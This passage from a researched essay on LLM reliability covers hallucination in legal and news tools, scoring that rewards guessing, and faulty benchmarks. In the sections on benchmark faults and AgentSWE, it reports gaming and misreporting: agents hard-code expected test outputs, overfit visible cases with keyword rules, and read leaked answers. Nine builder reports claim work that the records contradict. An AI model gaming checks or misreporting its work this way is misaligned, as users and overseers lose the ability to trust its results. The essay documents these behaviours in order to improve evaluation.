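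Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect solution. Suppose the model gets 99.8% of single moves right.

| Lead required (k) | Errors expected in the whole task | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.008 | 99.2% |

Each additional vote divides the error rate by about 500, while the number of calls grows much more slowly. The calculation holds only if the votes are independent. As in self-consistency voting, a mistake the model usually makes would win the vote.

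The method also needs a task that someone can divide into small pieces in advance. A short description must contain everything needed to do each piece, and correct answers must be easy to match with one another. The Tower of Hanoi meets these conditions once the strategy is in the prompt, and so does copying figures from thousands of invoices. Large formal proofs nearly meet them, with a proof checker in place of the vote.

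METR deliberately excludes long routine work from its time-horizon measure. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Nobody can write out those steps beforehand, and a fresh model call that sees only the present state would lack the necessary history. Voting on each step can therefore make long routine work reliable while doing little for the tasks that define a long time horizon.

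### Requests spread over several turns

A conversation with a person can't be cut into separate pieces, because each message changes the meaning of the earlier ones. For example, a manager might ask for a list of the shop's best customers, then explain over three more messages that she means the ones who spent the most, that she wants only this year, and that refunds should not count. She could have asked for the same list by putting all four points in one message.

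In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one turn at a time, in more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. Across six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the full instruction at once. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, the models did almost as well as with the original instruction, so the splitting had lost little information.

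The models' best attempts got only somewhat worse. Laban and colleagues measured unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of a model's scores on repeated attempts at the same instruction, and this gap more than doubled. Models tended to propose a full answer after the first message, guessing at missing details, and then kept those guesses when later messages contradicted them. In the manager's case, a model might first write a query that ranks customers by number of orders and keep part of it to the end. The reasoning models in the study, including o3, did no better.

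Repeating all the earlier pieces at the end of the conversation recovered part of the loss. Starting a new conversation with the complete request gives the same benefit and also removes the model's early guesses from its context.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models still guess too soon in some settings, as GPT-5.4 did with some of the incomplete requests in Liu and Han's test. That test did not compare requests given in one message with the same requests split across several, so it cannot show whether the 39% loss has shrunk.

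## False statements, retrieved sources and declining to answer

Models guess at facts as well as at details a user has not yet given. In early 2024 many companies expected retrieval to end this kind of hallucination. Legal research was an obvious market, since some US lawyers had already got into trouble for citing cases ChatGPT invented. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext said its product "does not make up facts".

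### A test of legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these products between March and May 2024. They publicly registered their 202 questions beforehand, so they could not choose them to suit the result. Eighty were general questions of law, 70 depended on a particular court or a recent change in the law, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. For example, one asked for a case showing that a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

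The researchers graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no sources for its main claims. The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
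|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Retrieval helped, since all three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. But Ask Practical Law AI, which searched only articles by its owner's staff lawyers, failed to give a complete answer to most questions, and nearly half of its complete answers were still hallucinations. A tool that often declines to answer is more dependable only if it declines the questions it would have got wrong. Westlaw's high hallucination rate may come partly from its longer answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and so had more room for a false statement.

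Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions, so these are not error rates for everyday legal work. LexisNexis also released a new version soon after the test. The results still contradict the advertising of the time. LexisNexis's promise was true only in the sense that its links led to real documents.

### How an answer with a source can still be wrong

Suppose a lawyer asks a research tool whether police in California may search a car without a warrant because the driver cannot produce identification. An older decision, *Arturo D.*, allowed a limited search, but a later one, *People v. Lopez*, overruled it. The tool can go wrong at four points.

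| What goes wrong | How it could happen here | An actual error in the study |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses the right document | It returns *Arturo D.* but not *Lopez* | Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI used a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated term |
| The model misreads the document | It takes *Lopez*'s description of the old rule for the court's decision | Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the US Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States* |
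| Two documents contradict each other | It receives both cases and follows the older one | Lexis+ AI called a question unsettled because older rulings by lower courts disagreed with the controlling decision |
| The citation does not support the statement | It correctly says that *Arturo D.* no longer applies, but cites a case about searching houses | Lexis+ AI explained the "clean-up doctrine" with a case that discusses only the "clean hands" doctrine |

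In the study, Lexis+ AI presented the rule from *Arturo D.* as current law and cited *Lopez*, the case that overruled it. A lawyer who clicked on the link would find a real decision on the right subject and would have to read it to discover the mistake. An invented case is easier to catch because it isn't in any database.

The remedy depends on which step fails. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Errors in reasoning about the documents contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, so better search would have helped Westlaw less. The banking agents in τ-Knowledge often failed even when they had the right documents. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated claims from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software hid the citations. If so, the claims most likely to be false would also be the hardest to check.

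### News answers

Assistants that search the web have similar problems with news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20% of the answers (EBU press release, 2025). Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of the other assistants, largely because of poor sourcing.

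A companion guide from the BBC and EBU distinguishes between sourcing failures such as inventing a link, making a claim about a source that readers cannot verify, and crediting the wrong outlet for a story that several have carried. The guide also lists refusals to answer legitimate news questions as failures, so an assistant could not do well simply by declining more often.

The full BBC/EBU report found improvements since an earlier BBC study but warned against comparing the two directly. The results describe four consumer products as they were in 2025. The EBU cites a survey in which 7% of online news readers, and 15% of those under 25, were already getting news from AI assistants.

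### Why models invent facts

Neither study explains why a model that lacks a fact gives an answer anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

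The first part of the explanation is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A model can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but no pattern connects a person's name with a birthday. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. Using a method that goes back to Alan Turing, we can estimate that about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. A model that imitates the source well will make such statements about as often, and almost all of them will be wrong because it has no information about these dates.

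For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training statements, s is the share of those statements whose fact appears only once, and E is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. With s at 20% and N at 100 million, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the model's error rate must be at least 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 statements, the third term is about 90 points, so the formula sets no minimum error rate.

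The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the probability that the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and the probability of those statements in the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its prediction error just by rescaling its probabilities. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier form of the result that did not allow for a model that outputs "I don't know".

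Hallucination is still avoidable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. Its δ is large because it does not imitate the text. The theorem therefore applies to a model fresh from pretraining, and later training could in principle stop the model from hallucinating.

Some errors come from how a model receives text rather than from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, so the letters are hard to count in one step. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spells the word out and correctly finds one D. Reasoning can supply a count, but not a birthday that was missing from the training text. The October 2026 results for HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, fit this distinction. Artificial Analysis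 (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78% on reasoning questions and 58% on knowledge questions, while GPT-6 Astra scored 78% and 50%.

### How scoring rewards guessing

The second part of the explanation concerns evaluation and training after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers also favors guessing when it rewards only correct results.

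Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering has a positive expected score only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper gives 2 for this threshold, which does not match its own formula. A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, while one that is 60% likely to be right should decline, because its expected score is −0.6.

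A penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first declines the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. Without a penalty, the second model ranks higher, 64 to 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, its 36 wrong guesses reduce its score to 28, while the first model still scores 60.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
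|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 60 | 64 |
| 1 point | 60 | 28 |
| 3 points | 60 | −44 |

Researchers had used such penalties before, mostly in specialized hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because developers care most about the mainstream tests, where guessing still raises scores. They want those tests to penalize errors too, and to state the threshold in the question itself so that a model can adjust how readily it answers to the size of the penalty.

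### Objections to the explanation

*Innovation* (2026) objects that Kalai and Vempala's original framework defines a fact as anything that the source of the training text can contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it made a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that the many errors in real text should make models err more often, so their minimum still holds.

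The theorem about birthdays also does not cover many of the errors that matter in practice. Westlaw's tool reversed the holding in *Robers* even though the correct answer was in the decision, so how often the fact appeared in the training text does not explain the mistake. Kalai and colleagues say that their broader argument about scoring still applies to models with search, because a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers rewards guessing whenever the search fails.

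That argument shows that guessing is the best strategy on most tests, but it doesn't show how much those tests cause models to guess. Developers can train a model by rewarding it for admitting ignorance, regardless of how public benchmarks score such answers. Penalties for wrong answers help only if a model can estimate its chance of being right. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

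Sorting answers into right, wrong and declined is too coarse for many uses. A wrong birthday and a wrong dose of medicine would lose the same number of points, and a long biography with one wrong date would count as an error, the same as one that is wrong throughout. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and defend their rule as a practical improvement on scoring answers only as right or wrong.

### Whether reasoning models decline when they should

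*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention, or declining to answer when unsure, with 20 sets of questions. Some questions had no known answer, while others left out necessary information, contained a false premise or depended on facts that had changed. Among the 20 leading models tested, larger models did only slightly better. Training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which developers train reasoning models on most directly.

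Models may answer questions they should decline because they fail to act on information they have. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved, but often do not decline unsolvable ones. One would expect this if training had never rewarded declining. The behavior also resembles the invented tool calls described earlier, which became more common after training for reasoning.

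Most of these models are now old, and the recent evidence is mixed. It comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 subjects in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. One asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so "25" counts as partly right and "28.0" as wrong. The models have no access to search, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The score is

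100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / (all questions)

This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t set to 0.5. In November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. The other 33 models gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
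| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

The first two rows come from the original study. The others come from successive Artificial Analysis leaderboards: *AA-Omniscience* for GPT-5.5, a later edition for Fable 5.1, and *AA-Omniscience v1.1* for Fable 5.2. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published figures.

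Claude Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5 in 2025 because it declined more often, although it answered slightly fewer questions correctly. Fable 5.2 instead improved on Fable 5.1 by answering more questions correctly. Wrong answers halved, while the share of questions it declined or only partly answered stayed at 9%. Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, so the two Fable versions were given somewhat different questions. Because the revision lowered scores by an average of 2 points, the real gain may be slightly larger than it seems.

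More reasoning when answering seems to help some models and harm others. When Fable 5.2 went from its high to its maximum reasoning setting, right answers rose from 77% to 79% and wrong ones fell from 13% to 12%. Gemini 4 Carbon may respond differently. At its medium setting, it has the lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard, at 4%. But evaluators ran it at its high setting when Google released it in October, and *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported a higher rate than that of its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

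### Fewer wrong answers or more right ones

Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that were not right. It therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly, instead of declining, when it does not know. Of Fable 5.2's answers, 21% were not right and 12% were wrong, so its hallucination rate is about 57%. A very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, once had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 1%, probably because it declined almost every question it couldn't answer, which for a model of its size would be most of the test.

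Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon show the trade-off between wrong answers and refusals among the leading models. Argon's hallucination rate is also 4%. No model scored above 48 when Artificial Analysis introduced the revised test, so Argon can have answered at most about half of the questions correctly. It would then have answered 2% to 4% of all questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the rest. The table assumes that Argon got 50 out of 100 questions right and two wrong, and shows how each model would score under different penalties.

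| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold t | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 79 | 50 |
| 1 point | 0.5 | 67 | 48 |
| 3 points | 0.75 | 43 | 44 |
| 9 points | 0.9 | −29 | 32 |

Fable 5.2 is the better choice where a wrong answer does little harm, for example in brainstorming or a quiz, and Argon is better where a wrong answer does much more harm than a missing one. The models were not told about these penalties, so Fable 5.2 might decline more often if it were told that an error loses 9 points.

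Mainstream rankings have begun to reward models for not guessing. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a combined score that developers often advertise, now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. If the hallucination score is 100% minus the hallucination rate, the guessing model in the earlier example would gain 0.4 index points for its four correct guesses and lose 5 for the rest. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's high ranking on an earlier version of the index partly to fewer hallucinations. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists AA-Omniscience among the four tests on which Carbon led when it took first place.

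Humanity's Last Exam was one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for declining to answer, but Artificial Analysis now uses a multiple-choice version with an added option to decline. In a test of legal work built with the company Harvey, Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a document that contains a serious hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Many coding and science tests still mark a task only as passed or failed, so an agent gains nothing by reporting that it could not finish.

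Declining to answer can also help a model use tools better. If a model declines because it lacks a fact, the software around it can send the question to a search engine, whereas a confident wrong answer gives no sign that a search is needed. Jackson and colleagues suggest pairing a search system with models that have less factual knowledge but rarely guess, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. In 2025 it answered 16% of the questions correctly, but gave wrong answers to just 26% of the rest.

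## Faults in the benchmarks

A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing, even when its scoring works as intended. Other faults are harder to see, because the answer key may be wrong, the answers may have leaked, or an agent may pass without doing the task. Even a sound test can be too small to distinguish between two models.

### Wrong answer keys

τ-bench, the customer service test, grades agents against a reference solution, so a mistake in that solution makes a correct agent fail. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every airline and retail task by hand. In one airline task, a customer complains about a delayed flight. The policy allows a compensation certificate only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, and this customer wants neither. The reference solution sends a $150 certificate anyway, so an agent that follows the policy fails.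 In a retail task, the reference solution exchanges a product for the identical product, which the policy forbids.

Many requests were also too vague. A simulated customer with two credit cards on file might ask to pay with "the credit card", though the grader accepted only one of them. Cuadron and colleagues found requests this vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. They estimated that the faults had limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. After correcting the tasks, they ran three models three times each.

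| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 rose from last to first, gaining 33.6 points, after the benchmark's requests were clarified and its answers corrected. With only 50 tasks, the original scores were too close to rank the models, but a gain this size is too large to be chance. Some of it may come from the clearer requests rather than the corrected answers.

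In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the 24 τ-bench airline tasks with known errors and kept the other 26. Accuracy rose for all agents. The best accuracy on their group's leaderboards is 58.8% for all 50 tasks (*τ-bench (airline, original)*) and 83.1% for the 26 (*τ-bench (airline, clean)*), although the remaining tasks may also be easier than those removed.

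The agents also looked better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their measured success rate. Suppose an agent is 90% confident on every task and completes 90% of them correctly. If the answer key is wrong on a fifth of the tasks, the agent's measured success rate is 72%, and it appears overconfident by 18 points. Consistency did not reliably improve. This is expected, because an agent that the grader wrongly fails on every run still gets the same result each time.

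Wrong answer keys matter more as models get better. If five questions on a 100-question test have wrong keys, those keys account for few of the apparent errors when a model fails half the questions, but about five in six when it gets 99% of the sound questions right. Developers tend to retire a test at this point because they assume the remaining errors come from faults in the test.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked that assumption by making "platinum" versions of fifteen older tests. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that any model got wrong. They then corrected wrong answers and removed unclear or contradictory questions. One arithmetic problem gives 14 bags, 28 cookies and 86 candies and asks for the number of bags of cookies, but the answer key listed 2 instead of 14.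 A GSM8K problem begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "each of the twenty stalls". Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 of the 300 GSM8K questions they examined, and found that GSM8K's flaws outnumbered the errors reported for the leading models.

The models still made real errors on the sound questions. In one question, a person stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, failed to work out that "it" meant the coffee. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, but the problem with the tests does not depend on the models' age.

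More careful annotation doesn't reliably prevent wrong answer keys. BIRD, a test of writing database queries, used double-blind annotation followed by expert review, but *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found errors throughout a subset of it.

### Answers in the harness

A model can receive test answers in its prompt even if it never trained on them. Some harnesses include a few solved examples in the prompt. One harness that Princeton's team used for τ-bench had a file of examples that contained tasks from the test itself. The team removed all results from that harness on December 8, 2025, according to its leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*, and now uses a harness without examples.

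Such a leak is easy to fix once someone reads the file, because researchers can retest the same model in a clean harness. But if a model has already trained on the answers, nobody can remove them from it.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, which grades code repairs with each project's own tests. Three engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported SWE-bench Verified scores for almost every major model. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting these scores and urged others to do the same.

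The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One problem is to make a diagram tool read type hints in Python code. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the request does not mention, so a working repair with another function name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the request did not mention. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

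OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only that the request did not specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its chain of thought that the software had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 problems account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

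To look for memorised answers more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns per problem. GPT-5 had the human repair and tried different prompts to make the other model reproduce it. All three models reproduced some repairs or problem texts in detail, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 could have revealed the repair in its prompts, so OpenAI had another model check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand. The test shows that the models had been trained on some of the problems, but it does not measure how many points this added to their scores.

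The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a commercial motive for retiring it, since a contaminated test can make rivals look better. Even with such a motive, the tests would still be faulty, and anyone can inspect them. OpenAI's own model was also among those that had memorised repairs.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. It comes from the data company Scale AI and has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation. Reviewers supported by AI agents judged 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. From these counts, OpenAI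 estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The best score is therefore higher than the share of sound tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete repair passes, but there are too few of these to explain the difference. Models must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests, by following common naming habits, by luck or from memory. OpenAI named no single successor to the benchmark, but it called for experienced programmers to write new tests specifically for models, because a project's own tests are written to check one particular change, not every valid way of making it.

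### Passing without doing the task

A program that returns nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks, while GPT-4o scores about 35%. Some of these tasks are requests that the policy forbids, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed. The right outcome for them is an unaltered database, so an agent that never acts passes every time. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report this result in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* as an example of poor task validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can succeed only when it has the ability being tested. They also ask for outcome validity, which means that the grader passes an attempt only if the agent has done the task.

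They also found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a test of paid programming jobs, without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random inputs were not varied enough. Suppose a program should return 0 for any negative number and leave positive numbers unchanged. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns 0 passes. An earlier study had found that KernelBench also left the correct results in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

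Zhu and colleagues turned such cases into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Its items include clearing leftover data between tasks, keeping the answers out of the agent's reach, writing a program that proves each task solvable, and investigating when agents fail easy tasks but pass hard ones. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, reduced its overestimate by 33 points. A benchmark earns one point for each item it satisfies, whether failing that item would shift agents' scores by five points or a hundred, so the total is a poor measure of how wrong the benchmark's results are.

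Capable agents can find shortcuts that a benchmark's developers never considered. An agent with web access can look up the answers to a public test. If a test's copy of a software project includes the project's later history, an agent can find the human-written fix there and copy it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of leading coding models, cites a 2025 report of such loopholes in SWE-bench.

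*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) measured how far results on visible examples carry over to hidden ones. The researchers asked coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. Of the 25 tasks, ten were to build a new agent, ten were to add to an existing product, and five were to improve a working agent's score. For the first two kinds, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases, and the researchers then tested the finished agent on six hidden cases.

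| Result | On visible cases | On hidden cases |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven new agents with visible scores of 90 or more | 90 or more | 9.9 on average |
| One addition built by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 28.3 |
| Average improvement to a working agent's score | 13.1 points | 1.8 points |

One of the eleven had the expected results for its two visible cases hard-coded. When asked to improve an agent for office tasks, two DeepSeek models wrote rules that recognised the visible kinds of task by keyword. One of them gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

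Overfitting, meaning work that fits the visible cases and little else, explains only part of the drop to 9.9. The hidden cases were designed to cover requirements that the examples left out, and 58% of the hidden runs examined failed a basic check, mostly because the new agent crashed or ran out of time. The last row is better evidence of overfitting, because its visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. Some of that gap comes from selection, since the researchers kept whichever of each builder's versions scored best on the visible cases, and the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. But Wang and colleagues also read the work and found rules made for particular visible cases in 14 of the 25 attempts.

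A user cannot rely on the builder's own report to notice the problem. The researchers checked 61 final reports for new and improved agents and found that nine claimed work that the records contradicted. None of those nine admitted partial failure.

### How much of a difference is chance

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Another 100 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from all the questions it could have asked. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is then

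SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For 60% on 100 questions, it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or about 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, here from about 50% to 70%. Halving its width takes four times as many questions.

Many published rankings depend on small differences in score. The top eight agents in *TAU-bench Airline* scored between 48% and 56% on 50 tasks, with one attempt per task. The standard error of each score is about 7 points, so their order is very weak evidence of which agents are better. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) argues that the SWE-bench leaderboard can no longer show which of its top entries is better either.

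A better comparison looks at the questions one by one. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 520 | 110 |
| A wrong | 80 | 290 |

Suppose model A scores 63% and model B scores 60% on the same 1,000 questions. If an analyst treats the scores as unrelated, the difference has a standard error of √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 2.2 points. The 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 7.3, so B could be the better model. In a paired comparison, the analyst gives each question +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average is still 3 points, but if exactly one model is right on 19% of the questions, its standard error is √((0.19 − 0.03²) / 1000), or 1.4 points. The interval now runs from 0.3 to 5.7, which favours A. Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for both models, so an unlucky selection of questions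 lowers both scores and affects the difference less.

Related questions, like the variants in *GSM-Symbolic*, contain less information than their number suggests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller corrects for this with

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

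Here s_ic is the score on question i in group c, and s̄ is the overall average. The added term is large when questions in the same group tend to get similar scores. If 100 questions come in ten groups of ten, and a model gets either every question in a group right or every one wrong, a 60% score has a standard error of 15.5 points instead of 4.9. For real models on DROP, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

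Miller calculates that a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, even if the models' answers don't vary at random. When answers do vary, giving a model ten attempts at each question instead of one lowers the smallest difference that a 198-question test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute, because a question that a model sometimes gets right may become one it always gets right or always gets wrong, which makes the score depend more on which questions are in the test.

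Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Error bars account only for random variation. The 24 faulty airline tasks pushed scores in the same direction on every run, so repeating the runs would not have revealed them.

### Models as judges

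A program can compare databases or run code, but it cannot grade a research report, so developers often use another language model. In Bean and colleagues' review, 17.1% of the articles used one for at least part of the score. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the newly built agents, although it was also one of the builders. It finished third of five, so any bias towards its own work did not put it first.

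Model judges have known biases toward longer answers, the first answer in a pair, and answers like their own. Repeating a comparison with the order reversed exposes position bias, and choosing a judge from another developer makes it less similar to the model under test. A judge may also accept an agent's unsupported claim that it has met every requirement, so the Agentic Benchmark Checklist calls for evidence that a judge resists manipulation.

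The checklist also asks for evidence that a model judge agrees with human graders. Raw agreement can mislead when most attempts fail.

| | People pass it | People fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 12 | 10 |
| Judge fails it | 8 | 170 |

They agree on 91% of the attempts, but a judge that failed everything would agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

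It is 0.52 for the judge in the table and 0 for the judge that fails every attempt. The first judge's overall pass rate, 11%, is close to the people's 10%, although nearly half of the attempts it passes are wrong. That judge might be good enough to estimate an average but not to decide which individual results to trust.

Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. When two of Bean and colleagues' reviewers coded the same articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a similar scale, so the review's percentages partly reflect individual judgment.

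Researchers can avoid this difficulty by planting errors themselves. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) starts from correct runs by medical agents and introduces one mistake into each, such as a record from the wrong patient or a dose ten times too large. It also makes 60 harmless edits, such as adding a zero after the decimal point of a reported number. A good judge should lower its score for the mistakes but not for the harmless edits. All 18 dose errors and half of the 60 wrong-patient errors left the final answer unchanged, so a judge that read only the answer could not catch them. A judge may still do better on planted errors than on the subtler ones that agents make on their own.

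### Whether a test measures what its name promises

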